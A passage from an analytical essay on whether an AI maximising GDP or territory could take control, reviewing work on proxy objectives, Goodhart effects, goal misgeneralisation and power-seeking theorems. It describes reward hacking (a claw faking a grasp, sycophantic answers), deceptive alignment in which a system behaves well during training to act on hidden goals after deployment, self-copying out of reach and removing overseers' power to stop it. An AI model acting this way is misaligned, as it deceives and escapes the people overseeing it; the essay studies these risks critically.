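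GDP is also a weak target because people value output mostly for what it makes possible. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses a world with three states to show what can happen when an objective rewards a means as if it were an end. The ordinary state is worth nothing. A preparatory state is worth −1 per step and leads to a goal state worth, say, 100, which soon returns the agent to the ordinary state for a thousand steps on average. The best policy keeps passing through the preparatory state to the goal, and averages about 0.1 per step.

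Now suppose the designer also gives the preparatory state a reward of 5, because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there forever scores 5 per step, against about 0.1 for one that goes on to the goal. So it stays, even though its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result available. A planner that rewarded investment for its own sake could similarly keep a country saving for prosperity that never arrives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The proof uses a world designed to demonstrate the effect, and it doesn't show how many real economies resemble that world.

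### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could respond to this by adding the missing attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much the designer would have to add.

The designer has preferences over outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of future events. A function r* represents these preferences by giving each outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down, so they give the agent an approximation, r̂, which they must choose before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then learns how likely each outcome is under each policy it could follow, and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

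Marklund and colleagues again call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The first, which corresponds to baseline value, is the best an agent could do knowing nothing about the world or the designer's preferences. The second, which corresponds to orthogonal value, is the result when a fully informed agent maximises an unrelated objective.

They illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and its objective is an untrained network that assigns arbitrary scores to camera images, it will rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images. The untrained robot does no harm because it can't do much. The capable robot can reach outcomes that nobody would reach by accident, and most of those are bad for people, who need particular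 conditions to live.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about r* that r̂ must contain for the agent to stay at or above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/α) × KL(Bern(t) || Bern(z))

Here t is the safety threshold, and α is the attainability of the outcome that a capable agent would be most likely to reach if it tried. The near-zero value z is the average reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two coins are:

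KL = t log₂(t/z) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − z))

The KL factor is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome when nearly all outcomes are unsafe. The factor 1/α arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. In the simplest version of the proof, all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/α groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome that r̂ ranks highest in that group. r̂ must therefore rank a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, and picking out each of these outcomes takes its own bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, with a fallback for each case in which the earlier choices prove impossible.

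Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the near-zero value is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. The KL factor is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and the objective must contain about 2.33 million bits about people's preferences. This is only about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short book in plain text. The total depends much more on attainability than on the near-zero value. Cutting the near-zero value to 0.0001 raises the total to about 5.6 million bits, while cutting attainability to one in a trillion raises it to about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues have the larger scale in mind. They suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

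The international manual for national accounts exceeds 290 kilobytes, but its length doesn't make GDP a safe objective. Under the theorem, only information about what people prefer counts, and most of the manual concerns accounting, such as when to record a sale or which sector a pension fund belongs to.

Prices are a more plausible source of information about preferences, since they reflect what millions of buyers want. But the definition of GDP doesn't contain any particular prices. It values products at whatever prices prevail, and the system influences those prices. Even if an objective contained as many bits about preferences as the theorem requires, that wouldn't guarantee safety, because the theorem shows only that this many are necessary, not that they are sufficient.

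### Whether the assumptions hold

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is clearly false, because someone who knows that people dislike starving in a world with a billion robots can infer that they would also dislike starving in a world with two billion. A short rule such as "everyone has enough to eat" excludes a vast number of bad outcomes.

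Marklund and colleagues respond to this with Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into cells, so that every outcome in a cell has the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. The formula is the same, except that α is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not help much, because if the world is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it. The number of fallbacks can then remain in the millions or billions.

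That reply works for narrow groups of futures, such as those that differ only in the colour of a few buildings. It works less well for a broad group such as "futures in which everyone has enough to eat", because a capable agent could almost certainly reach some such future. If α is close to 1, the example above requires only about 2.3 bits, and the theorem no longer rules out short objectives. Real preferences don't divide into such neat groups, so the requirement could lie anywhere between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from current industrial methods is therefore stronger than the theorems support.

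These points do not make GDP a safe objective, because GDP lacks even the few bits of information that would rule out starvation. They do mean that the case against GDP depends mainly on concrete examples, such as the machine economy, and only weakly on the claim that every short objective is dangerous.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can attain, but in practice the two are related. People have spent centuries building farms, hospitals and factories to produce things they want, so those things are easier to attain than random outcomes. This probably makes real objectives safer than the theorem suggests, at least until an agent has the means to build very different things.

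Another assumption is that the agent knows the environment and chooses the best possible policy for r̂. Real systems know much less, and whether trained systems maximise anything is a separate question. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy the system without further learning, but they do not determine when such a system is safe.

Finally, the results cover only objectives that score outcomes. GDP is such an objective, because the total is the same whether a factory's owner bought the land or stole it. But a government would probably not tell a system to maximise GDP by any means. It might train the system to imitate the actions of honest officials, or reject any plan that broke the law. The theorems don't apply to objectives that judge actions directly. The drawback is that a system restricted to methods its overseers already understand may find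 fewer new ones, and finding new methods is much of the reason for building it.

### Optimising a little

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can supply, some objective improves on the baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough. The theorem requires only that some of the policies a completely uninformed agent might follow are sometimes better than others.

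Here, an agent that optimises gently starts from a set of policies with given probabilities and makes high-scoring ones more likely without moving too far from those probabilities. It multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambda (λ) is the optimisation pressure.

The theorem does not establish that GDP is one of these helpful objectives. Its proof uses a weakened copy of the true reward plus random noise, whereas the errors in GDP are systematic. But an intermediate step in the proof gives a test that applies to GDP. A small amount of pressure to raise GDP helps if, among the policies a government might otherwise have chosen, those that raise GDP more also tend to be better for people. That has probably been true of most ordinary economic policies.

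A hypothetical government with three policies shows what happens as the pressure to maximise GDP increases. A sensible reform raises GDP by 2 and welfare by 1. Doing nothing changes neither. The government starts with a probability of about a half of choosing each of these two. An extreme policy raises GDP by 20 but lowers welfare by 100, and its starting probability is one in a million.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the extreme policy | Expected welfare |
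| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.004% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| 1 | 99% | −99 |

A weak GDP optimiser does better than the government would have done without one. At λ = 0.5 the sensible reform is still by far the most likely choice, but the small chance of disaster already outweighs the benefit. An official watching the system at low pressure would see only reforms and might conclude that more pressure was safe. The numbers are arbitrary, and with a less extreme third policy the government could apply much more pressure before the risk outweighed the benefit.

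Developers already use a version of this remedy when they penalise a language model for moving too far from the model they started with. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that the penalty works when large errors in the reward are rare enough. If errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that huge ones are more common, some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with the safer case. We have less reason to be confident about GDP, because in a simple model production by and for machines can compound without limit, and so can the gap between GDP and welfare.

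Other remedies change the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep improving welfare by repeatedly updating the robot's objective to the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might be wasteful, the person can rule out a loss only by switching it off at once. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, so they would struggle to know which attributes to choose.

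Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when life starts to get worse. This requires only that people can tell whether life is getting better or worse, and that the system lets them switch it off. The approach suits public policy reasonably well, but the effects of a growth policy can take decades to appear, and a drought or a war could hide them.

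A system could also keep learning what people want while it acts. Van Roy notes that the story of King Midas would have ended better if the genie had asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. However, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) observe in *Extinction Risks from AI* that a system trained on human feedback indefinitely is in effect maximising human approval over the long term, so continual feedback can become a target too.

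### Whether a model could settle the question

Kovarik and colleagues examine a much stronger claim, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a system pursues it to the extreme. They call this extinction-level Goodhart's law. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a mathematical model would need to contain to test the usual argument for it. That argument says that human values are hard to specify exactly, that a system with a flawed goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, that people depend on that world, and that a powerful enough system can get around any restrictions.

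A model that left out one of these steps could not test the argument, just as a model with a stationary Moon could not test the worry that a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. So Kovarik and colleagues list some minimum requirements:

- Things that people care about, such as being alive, must be built from simpler parts. A model that has "help" and "harm" as buttons tells us nothing.
- The system must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
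- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The system must have some way around restrictions, such as persuading other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using effects its designers didn't know about.
- The model must be a serious attempt to resemble the real world.

The models in this field fall well short of the requirements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the things people care about as given quantities, and their model includes nobody the robot could persuade or deceive. Marklund and colleagues represent whole futures as items in a list, each with a reward. Kovarik and colleagues give a model of the Earth inside Minecraft as an example that meets the first three requirements but not the fourth.

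A model that met every requirement would probably be too complicated for anyone to find the best strategy and prove it was the best. Experiments would also be difficult, because a realistic test might need an AI system powerful enough to cause the disaster. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. A simple model in which everyone survives is no more informative than one in which everyone dies, so sceptics face this problem too.

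The claim about GDP is easier to assess because it concerns one goal instead of almost all of them, and because a catastrophe can fall short of extinction. One feasible route to disaster that also gives the highest GDP is enough to show that pushing GDP to its maximum conflicts with human interests. The machine economy is such a route if machines can replace human workers and GDP continues to count what machines make for each other. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish this kind of claim about extreme optimisation from a "quantitative version", which would estimate how much optimisation is enough to cause the harm. No existing model provides that estimate for GDP.

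## Whether a trained system would pursue the aggregate at all

The theorems about proxies assume an agent that already maximises a fixed objective. Developers can't write an objective directly into a neural network, so the takeover claim needs an account of how a system would come to pursue GDP. Developers could use GDP as the reward in training. A government could take a system that learned something else and tell it, in words, to raise GDP. Or developers could train a system towards a broader end, such as prosperity, and it could learn to pursue GDP instead because the two rose together during training.

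These need separate arguments. For example, showing that a reward need not become a goal does not show how a system would interpret an order.

### GDP as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of the method, expect future AI systems to learn mostly from this kind of experience. Their list of possible rewards, which the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, includes productivity, profit, income and "economic indicators". A reward based on GDP would be close to what they have suggested.

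Silver and Sutton, however, would have a second network combine many signals, not just GDP, into a reward that suits the user's request, and the user's feedback would adjust the mixture. Silver has suggested that such a system would change course if making too many paperclips distressed people. Byrnes replies that the agent could also score well by forcing people to look happy, but his reply assumes that the agent aims at its score, which is the point in dispute.

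The simplest reinforcement learning methods adjust the network after each action by

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. Moving the numbers along the gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), makes that action more likely. The step size α is a small constant. The reward R scales the movement and reverses it if R is negative, but the formula does not put a description of R into the network.

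In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a system trained with reward need not pursue reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to seize it and press it all day unless it was already acting for the sake of the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would gradually stop picking up rubbish.

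Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner thinks this doesn't show that it should produce systems that seek reward. The same reasoning would imply that people aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so, yet few people have that aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes along with it.

Suppose developers train a planner on ten thousand simulated budgets, and in every one more construction brings more GDP. A planner that aims at GDP and a planner that aims at construction would choose the same budgets and earn the same rewards, so the developers couldn't tell from the rewards which one they had trained. The two would behave differently only where more construction no longer raised GDP, such as in a country full of empty flats, where the planner that aims at GDP would stop building and the other would continue.

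Turner's objection is strongest against the idea that a planner would pursue the signal it receives, for instance by tampering with its own data feed. It is weaker against the idea that a planner would pursue actual output. Output is a feature of the world that accompanies the reward, so a planner could come to aim at it, just as a system could come to aim at getting rubbish into the bin.

The essay also covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without a planning algorithm. In a later note, Turner accepts that he overlooked the effect of first training a language model on text. Such a model has learned concepts of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may well strengthen them. Turner now treats the question as empirical.

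### Why training falls short of its own objective

A more general argument reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of how networks come to have goals. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective, and argues that the belief is almost certainly false for any real system. Let L be the average loss, or badness of results, across the situations a system will actually meet. The gap between the trained policy f̂ and the best possible policy f* then has three parts:

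L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best policy exactly. Estimation error arises because developers have only a sample of situations to train on. A growth planner, for example, would learn from past economies, none of them run by machines. Optimisation error arises because training finds good settings for the network but not the best ones, and developers often stop early on purpose.

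The paper treats all three errors as zero or more, but optimisation error can be negative, because a policy that fits the training data perfectly may do worse in the real world than one whose training stopped early. The total still can't be negative, and it would be zero only by extraordinary luck.

Estimation error matters most here because it can change what a system learns to respond to. A program trained to recognise insects from nature photographs may learn to look for leaves, and then fail when an insect is on a plate. The problem is harder for a powerful system because its own actions change the situations it meets. A planner that transformed an economy would make its training data out of date.

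This argument rules out treating the trained system as the perfect maximiser described in the theorems, but it does not show that a system trained on GDP would have some other goal. A planner could aim at GDP while making mistakes about how to raise it, just as a chess player who blunders is still trying to win.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that continued optimisation without a limit is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. Its reason is that nobody can describe the gap between intention and result mathematically, so developers can't tell it apart from the kind of gap that turns harmful under strong optimisation. But being unable to rule out a harmful gap is not evidence that the gap is usually harmful. The argument also makes a strict GDP maximiser less likely, since the same errors that keep developers from getting what they want would keep them from getting a system that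 pursues exactly GDP.

### Agents that learn and plan

Byrnes considers a different kind of system from Turner's. His agents make plans and have a learned *value function*, which estimates how good a plan would be. After the agent acts, the reward function scores what happened, and the system uses this score to correct the value function. When choosing what to do, the agent uses only the value function.

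Byrnes agrees that reward and goal can differ. His example is someone whose learned judgement leads them to refuse an addictive drug in advance, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. This can help the person, but if an agent could make the same kind of change, the developer who wrote its reward function would find it harder to predict what the agent would do. Correction also comes too late for some plans, since giving an agent a low score after it has copied itself to a computer outside the developers' reach doesn't retrieve the copy.

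A later FAQ, Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, adds that a part of the reward function that has never come into play has no influence on the agent's current aims. Suppose developers reward a planner for GDP and include an enormous penalty for famine. If no famine ever occurs in training, the planner learns nothing from the penalty. The developers would see a safeguard in their code, but the planner would judge plans without it.

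An agent relies more on its learned value function when it cannot look far ahead. A chess program that could search every line to the end of the game would need no learned estimates, because it could score each line by the actual result. No agent could do this for a national economy over twenty years. An agent planning over that period would have to rely mostly on learned estimates, and therefore on how well they carried over to economies unlike any it had seen.

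Byrnes answers the objection that these algorithms don't literally optimise their reward by arguing that the danger doesn't depend on it. He calls such agents "ruthless sociopaths" because they lack any concern for whether people live or die, and an agent can lack that concern while making mistakes or pursuing several things. An AI system that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. If a system lacked long-term goals, Byrnes expects developers would keep working until they built one that had them, because hard projects such as the moon landing need someone who wants the result.

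That reply is persuasive about callousness, but accepting it means giving up the specific claim about GDP. Condition 2 requires a system that pursues the aggregate itself. A planner that wanted factories, exports and a large budget for itself would not meet the condition, though people might have just as much to fear from it. The moon landing is also a less clear example than it seems, because some people wanted the whole result but thousands of engineers had much narrower tasks. A government could divide growth policy among AI systems in a similar way.

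Would a system trained on GDP be likely to end up with GDP as its goal? Byrnes discusses an AI system that is rewarded whenever a supervisor smiles, and gives reasons to expect it to want smiles rather than to want to be nice. They include how easy the concept is to learn, how closely it correlates with the reward, and how soon the reward follows. GDP does well on the first two, because any system trained on text has the concept and the correlation is perfect if the reward is the GDP figure.

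A country that publishes quarterly GDP figures produces only forty in ten years, far too few to train a large network by trial and error. Developers would have to use a simulated economy, or faster measures such as sales and tax receipts. The system would then learn from those measures and might come to pursue one of them instead of GDP.

### GDP as a stand-in

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure by behaviour. It occurs when a system in a new setting has the abilities needed for the intended goal but acts in a way that fits some other goal. A system counts as having an ability if a little further training or a suitable prompt is enough to bring it out. The definition doesn't require the system to contain any representation of a goal.

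One of their experiments uses a grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent that has one, the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around, then switch to apples.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps and tested it on games of 200. There are nearly always monsters in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when monsters are near. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless. The agent trained on short games kept collecting shields anyway. Averaged over 100 test games, it took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Its behaviour lay somewhere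 between always preferring shields and pursuing the intended goal.

The agent had earned points for eating apples and had never been rewarded for picking up a shield in itself. The training therefore contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but the agent could do well without using it. An agent trained on 100-step games, which sometimes continued after the monsters had gone, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

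The shield experiment is a fair model of how output might become a goal. In poor countries, raising output is usually a good way to make people better off. A planner trained only on poor countries could learn to value output itself, just as the agent learned to collect shields, and keep raising it after people needed something else. The remedy in the experiment was to include situations where pursuing the means no longer achieved the end. For GDP, this would mean training on rich countries and on simulated machine economies in which output grows while people starve.

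An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards. Acting at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did less damage than following the bot.

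A third agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it cleared nearly every tree in most of its worlds and went through a long period with almost no reward before learning to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover. The agent was still learning throughout, so this suggests that continued training corrects a bad goal only if the damage is reversible.

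These toy worlds show that training can give a system a crude goal, but not how often this happens in large systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives three reasons to expect such goals in more advanced systems. Supervisors may make the same mistakes across many tasks, so that training repeatedly rewards those mistakes. A system may fixate on the mechanism that delivers its feedback. And some behaviours that nobody wanted, such as acquiring resources, are correlated with reward in nearly every task, so a system may learn to pursue them.

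All three could apply to a planner trained for prosperity. If officials judged every policy by its growth figures, their errors would consistently favour GDP. But the officials' approval would correlate with reward even more closely than GDP, and a larger budget helps with almost any task, so the planner could learn to pursue either of those instead. The case that it would pursue some crude stand-in for prosperity is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it would pursue GDP in particular.

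### From one country to the whole world

A system that did pursue GDP might care only about the country where it trained. But Ngo argues that AI systems will probably learn goals that extend to larger scales, even though nobody selects for such goals. He illustrates this with a tribe member who learns that there are a million tribes.

Kokotajlo explains the example by asking what evolution would have selected. "Seek to become the most important person" and "seek to become the most important person in your tribe" would have worked equally well as long as people knew only one tribe. Which one a person has is then basically a matter of chance, though the wider goal is perhaps more likely because it is simpler.

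One way to make this precise is to assign each goal a prior probability proportional to 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to describe it. If the words "in this country" add ten bits, the unrestricted goal is 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as the restricted one. Training in one country gives no evidence against the unrestricted goal. However, the number of bits depends on the language of the description. A network that has only modelled one economy might represent "output" as the output of that economy. The restriction would then add no bits, and extending the goal to other countries would take extra bits. A language model trained on text about every country is more likely to have the general concept.

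Garfinkel, replying to Ngo, did not find it natural to call this generalisation. His doubt is understandable, because the word implies that the system has drawn the right lesson from its examples, and nothing in the life of one tribe makes the wider goal the right one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested that "generalises to X" should mean only that the system does X in unfamiliar situations, whether or not X is correct. This settles the wording, but pursuing the wide goal and pursuing the narrow one then both count as generalising, so it remains open which goal a system would have.

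Ngo and colleagues offer some evidence that a system's goals can extend beyond the scope of its training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, mainly on English instructions, but it also followed instructions in French. This may be because "follow instructions" is simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, some people grow up wanting the approval of those around them and later seek it from millions of strangers online.

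The InstructGPT case is a problem for the takeover claim because the goal that spread beyond its training was obedience. If simple goals spread this way, "do what the government wants" may spread too, since it is no more complicated than "raise GDP". Simplicity helps explain why a crude goal might spread, but not why the system would have one in the first place.

### From one year to the distant future

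A system whose goal covers only this year's growth has little reason to plan for the next century, so it matters whether training on short tasks can produce long-term goals.

Ngo and colleagues describe one way that such goals could survive training. Suppose two systems have the same unwanted goal. A short-sighted one acts on the goal straight away, earns low reward, and is changed by training until it behaves as its developers want. A far-sighted one does what earns reward throughout training, so that training won't change its goal, and acts on the goal only after deployment. Developers who look only at rewards may take the far-sighted system for a success.

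For this to happen, the system must know that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond training, and be able to tell when training has ended. In a limited test by Ngo and colleagues, GPT-4 identified with complete accuracy which news articles could not have been in its original training data. This is some evidence that a model can notice a change of situation, but not that it has a long-term goal. The argument explains how any long-term goal could last once it exists, whether that goal is to raise GDP or to grow tulips.

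Late correction could also lengthen the period a system plans over. Suppose developers reward a planner for the growth recorded in each quarter, and it learns to inflate the figures. Auditors discover this two years later, and the developers add the case to the training data with a heavy penalty. The planner could learn not to falsify figures, or it could learn only to avoid falsifying them in ways that auditors will discover within two years. The second lesson would require it to consider a much longer period than a quarter, and each further round of late discoveries could extend that period again.

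This route depends on how developers respond. A ministry that relies on its own figures suffers when they are false, so it has a reason to find the cause and not just punish the cases it catches. It could also split the work among several systems and judge each by something people can check within days. But people would then need other AI systems to check work they can't follow themselves.

Even when control seems useful for a goal, a system trained on that goal may not seek it. In the discussion Ngo published, Kokotajlo predicts that if developers used natural selection to evolve a very good predictor, and gave it the means to act, they would eventually get one that took over the world and made it simple and easy to predict. Ngo objects that even if a takeover would improve predictions, the system would need motives and skills that lead to one, and it would have to acquire them in training,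 where takeover was impossible. A system trained to answer questions about an internet it can't edit may learn to want to understand the world rather than predict it, and simplifying the world makes only prediction easier.

A system can learn to forecast GDP growth from past data without producing any, but a system rewarded for growth has learned to cause it.

Developers could also reward only short-term results. Byrnes accepts that this might remove the incentive to disempower people, but thinks it would also remove the ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of what people want from such agents. The researcher Paul Christiano disputes this kind of trade-off in his comments on Ngo's report. A training objective can score each action by its likely long-term consequences at the time the system takes it. For instance, a panel of economists could rate a proposed tax reform by its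 expected effects over thirty years, and the system would receive its reward that day. Its reward would not depend on what GDP turned out to be, so it would gain nothing from controlling the country for those thirty years. But the quality of its plans would be limited by how well the economists could judge them.

### Whether a clever system would know what people meant

A common objection is that a system clever enough to take over a country would know that GDP was only shorthand. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop a philosophical version in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They take the standard argument for existential risk to combine two premises, that superintelligent AI would be out of human control and the orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals. In their view, the first premise needs *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals,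 while the second needs *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. They argue that the argument is therefore invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

But reflection needs some standard to judge by. A planner that cares only about output would judge by that standard that it should go on caring about output, because it would produce less if it stopped. It is also unclear whether escaping human control takes more than instrumental intelligence. Predicting how ministers will react and hiding a plan from them are both means to an end. Müller and Cannon show that anyone making the standard argument must specify what they mean by intelligence, but a defender can use the instrumental sense throughout and argue that it is enough for escaping control.

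The usual reply is Bostrom's point that a system can understand what people want without changing its own goal. Ngo and colleagues add that a more capable model can do worse at the task its developers intended because it is better at the task they specified. Byrnes cites an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children, but made a mistake. We would understand them and still fight any attempt to correct the error.

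The argument that a system will pursue what its developers wrote rather than what they meant works well for a reward function, because the training algorithm applies the code whatever the developers intended. An instruction is different because the system has learned to interpret the language it is written in, and developers train assistants to interpret requests as people mean them. A system that responded to "raise GDP" by starving the population would be failing at what its training rewarded, so anyone who predicts that failure needs to explain what would cause it.

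Goal misgeneralisation could lead a trained system to pursue an aggregate such as GDP. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large early language model, instructions to answer sums once all the values were known. They also gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When the sum was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was. It followed the pattern in the examples rather than the instructions. A language model used for economic policy could make a similar mistake if all its examples rewarded growth, though current models are much better at following instructions than Gopher was.

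Deception is another possible cause. A system with some other goal might carry out its orders sensibly while it needed people's trust. That could lead to a takeover, but the system would not be pursuing GDP.

Byrnes leaves today's language models out of his argument because he thinks their actions come mostly from imitating human text. He thinks a model's apparent niceness is some evidence that it is nice. Such a model, told to raise GDP, would probably act much like a competent official. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that literal-minded failures will return in a later generation of systems based on reinforcement learning, because their reward functions will be written in code. He also sees signs that language models behave more callously as developers add more reinforcement learning. The objection from understanding is therefore fairly strong for current assistants and much weaker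 for the systems that Silver and Sutton want to build.

Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumentally intelligent system could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. This supports the disruption claim.

### What developers reward in practice

Leading developers don't try to build assistants that maximise an economic total. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public framework for model behaviour, which includes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. Revenue and time on site are aggregates much like GDP, and serve as proxies for whether customers get something they value. So OpenAI has considered and rejected crude objectives of this kind, at least in its stated intentions.

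A statement of intent is weak evidence about what a model learns. Nobody can measure benefit to the user directly, so training has to rely on a score from human raters, another model or an automatic test. Ngo and colleagues collect cases in which systems learned to score well without doing what was intended. In one, people watched a simulated claw on video and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Language models have produced text that a learned reward model rated very highly but human readers rated badly, and they have matched their answers to the rater's stated opinions regardless of the truth.

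These cases show that a crude objective can get into training even when developers have something better in mind. But the objective in these cases is the grader's approval, and a system that learned to seek approval would raise GDP only while growth impressed its overseers.

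## Whether taking control would raise GDP or territory

A system could faithfully pursue an aggregate such as GDP across a whole country for decades and still have no reason to take power from people. Whether it has a reason depends on how much taking control would increase the total.

Territory is closely tied to taking control, because holding land means controlling it. Suppose a state has 2 million square kilometres, has no peaceful way to get more, and could try to conquer all 149 million on Earth. If it would lose everything by failing, trying still gives a larger expected area as long as the chance of success is above 2/149, or about 1.3 per cent. A system that cared only about expected area would therefore accept odds that no sane general would.

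Even then, conquest would not necessarily be an AI takeover, because the system could run the war while ministers kept the power to end it. The system would have a reason to remove that power if ministers were likely to make peace before the conquest was complete, as they surely would be at odds like these.

GDP does not include control, so taking control could raise it only indirectly. It would do so to the extent that people would otherwise block ways of raising output, for instance by insisting that resources go to growing food instead of building more machines, but the struggle for control could also lower GDP by wrecking factories or stopping trade.

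### Why power helps with most goals

The idea that power is useful for almost any purpose comes mainly from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom. They argue that some instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning they help with a very wide range of final goals. If so, we can predict that a capable agent will seek them even if we don't know its final goals. The usual list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals from being changed, and gaining resources, information and better abilities. As the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, most of these are forms of power or ways of getting it.

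A GDP maximiser would probably have more reason to protect its goal than to keep itself running, because GDP is the same whichever system raises it. If ministers replaced a growth planner with one that was better at raising GDP, the old planner would have no reason to object, but it would if the successor also gave some weight to leisure or forests. Most governments do care about such things.

The general argument needs a definition of "most" goals. A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, even that of an agent that gives away everything it owns, so we can't infer that a system will seek power just because it maximises something. In the discussion Ngo published, Garfinkel suggests reading Omohundro's argument as the claim that, for a very large share of utility functions, the best policy involves accumulating resources. He adds that this constrains AI design no more than car design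 is constrained by the fact that most possible cars lack working steering wheels. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had expected Omohundro's argument to hold, but changed his mind during the exchange.

Another commenter, Matthew Graves, defends a version based on the goals that people are likely to build. He compares the instrumental goals to aerodynamics, since people can build any plane they like but aerodynamics limits which ones stay in the air. Ngo replies that the pressure towards such goals depends on training. It would be strong in a simulated world where agents compete, and could be very weak for a system that learned language and then mathematics.

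This makes the argument about likely goals instead of all possible ones, as it needs to be. GDP and territory are both the kind of goal Graves has in mind, because a system with more resources can nearly always get more of either.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to formalise the general argument mathematically. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, its action affects which state comes next, and each state has a reward. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, and one with γ = 0 cares only about the next step.

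They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions:

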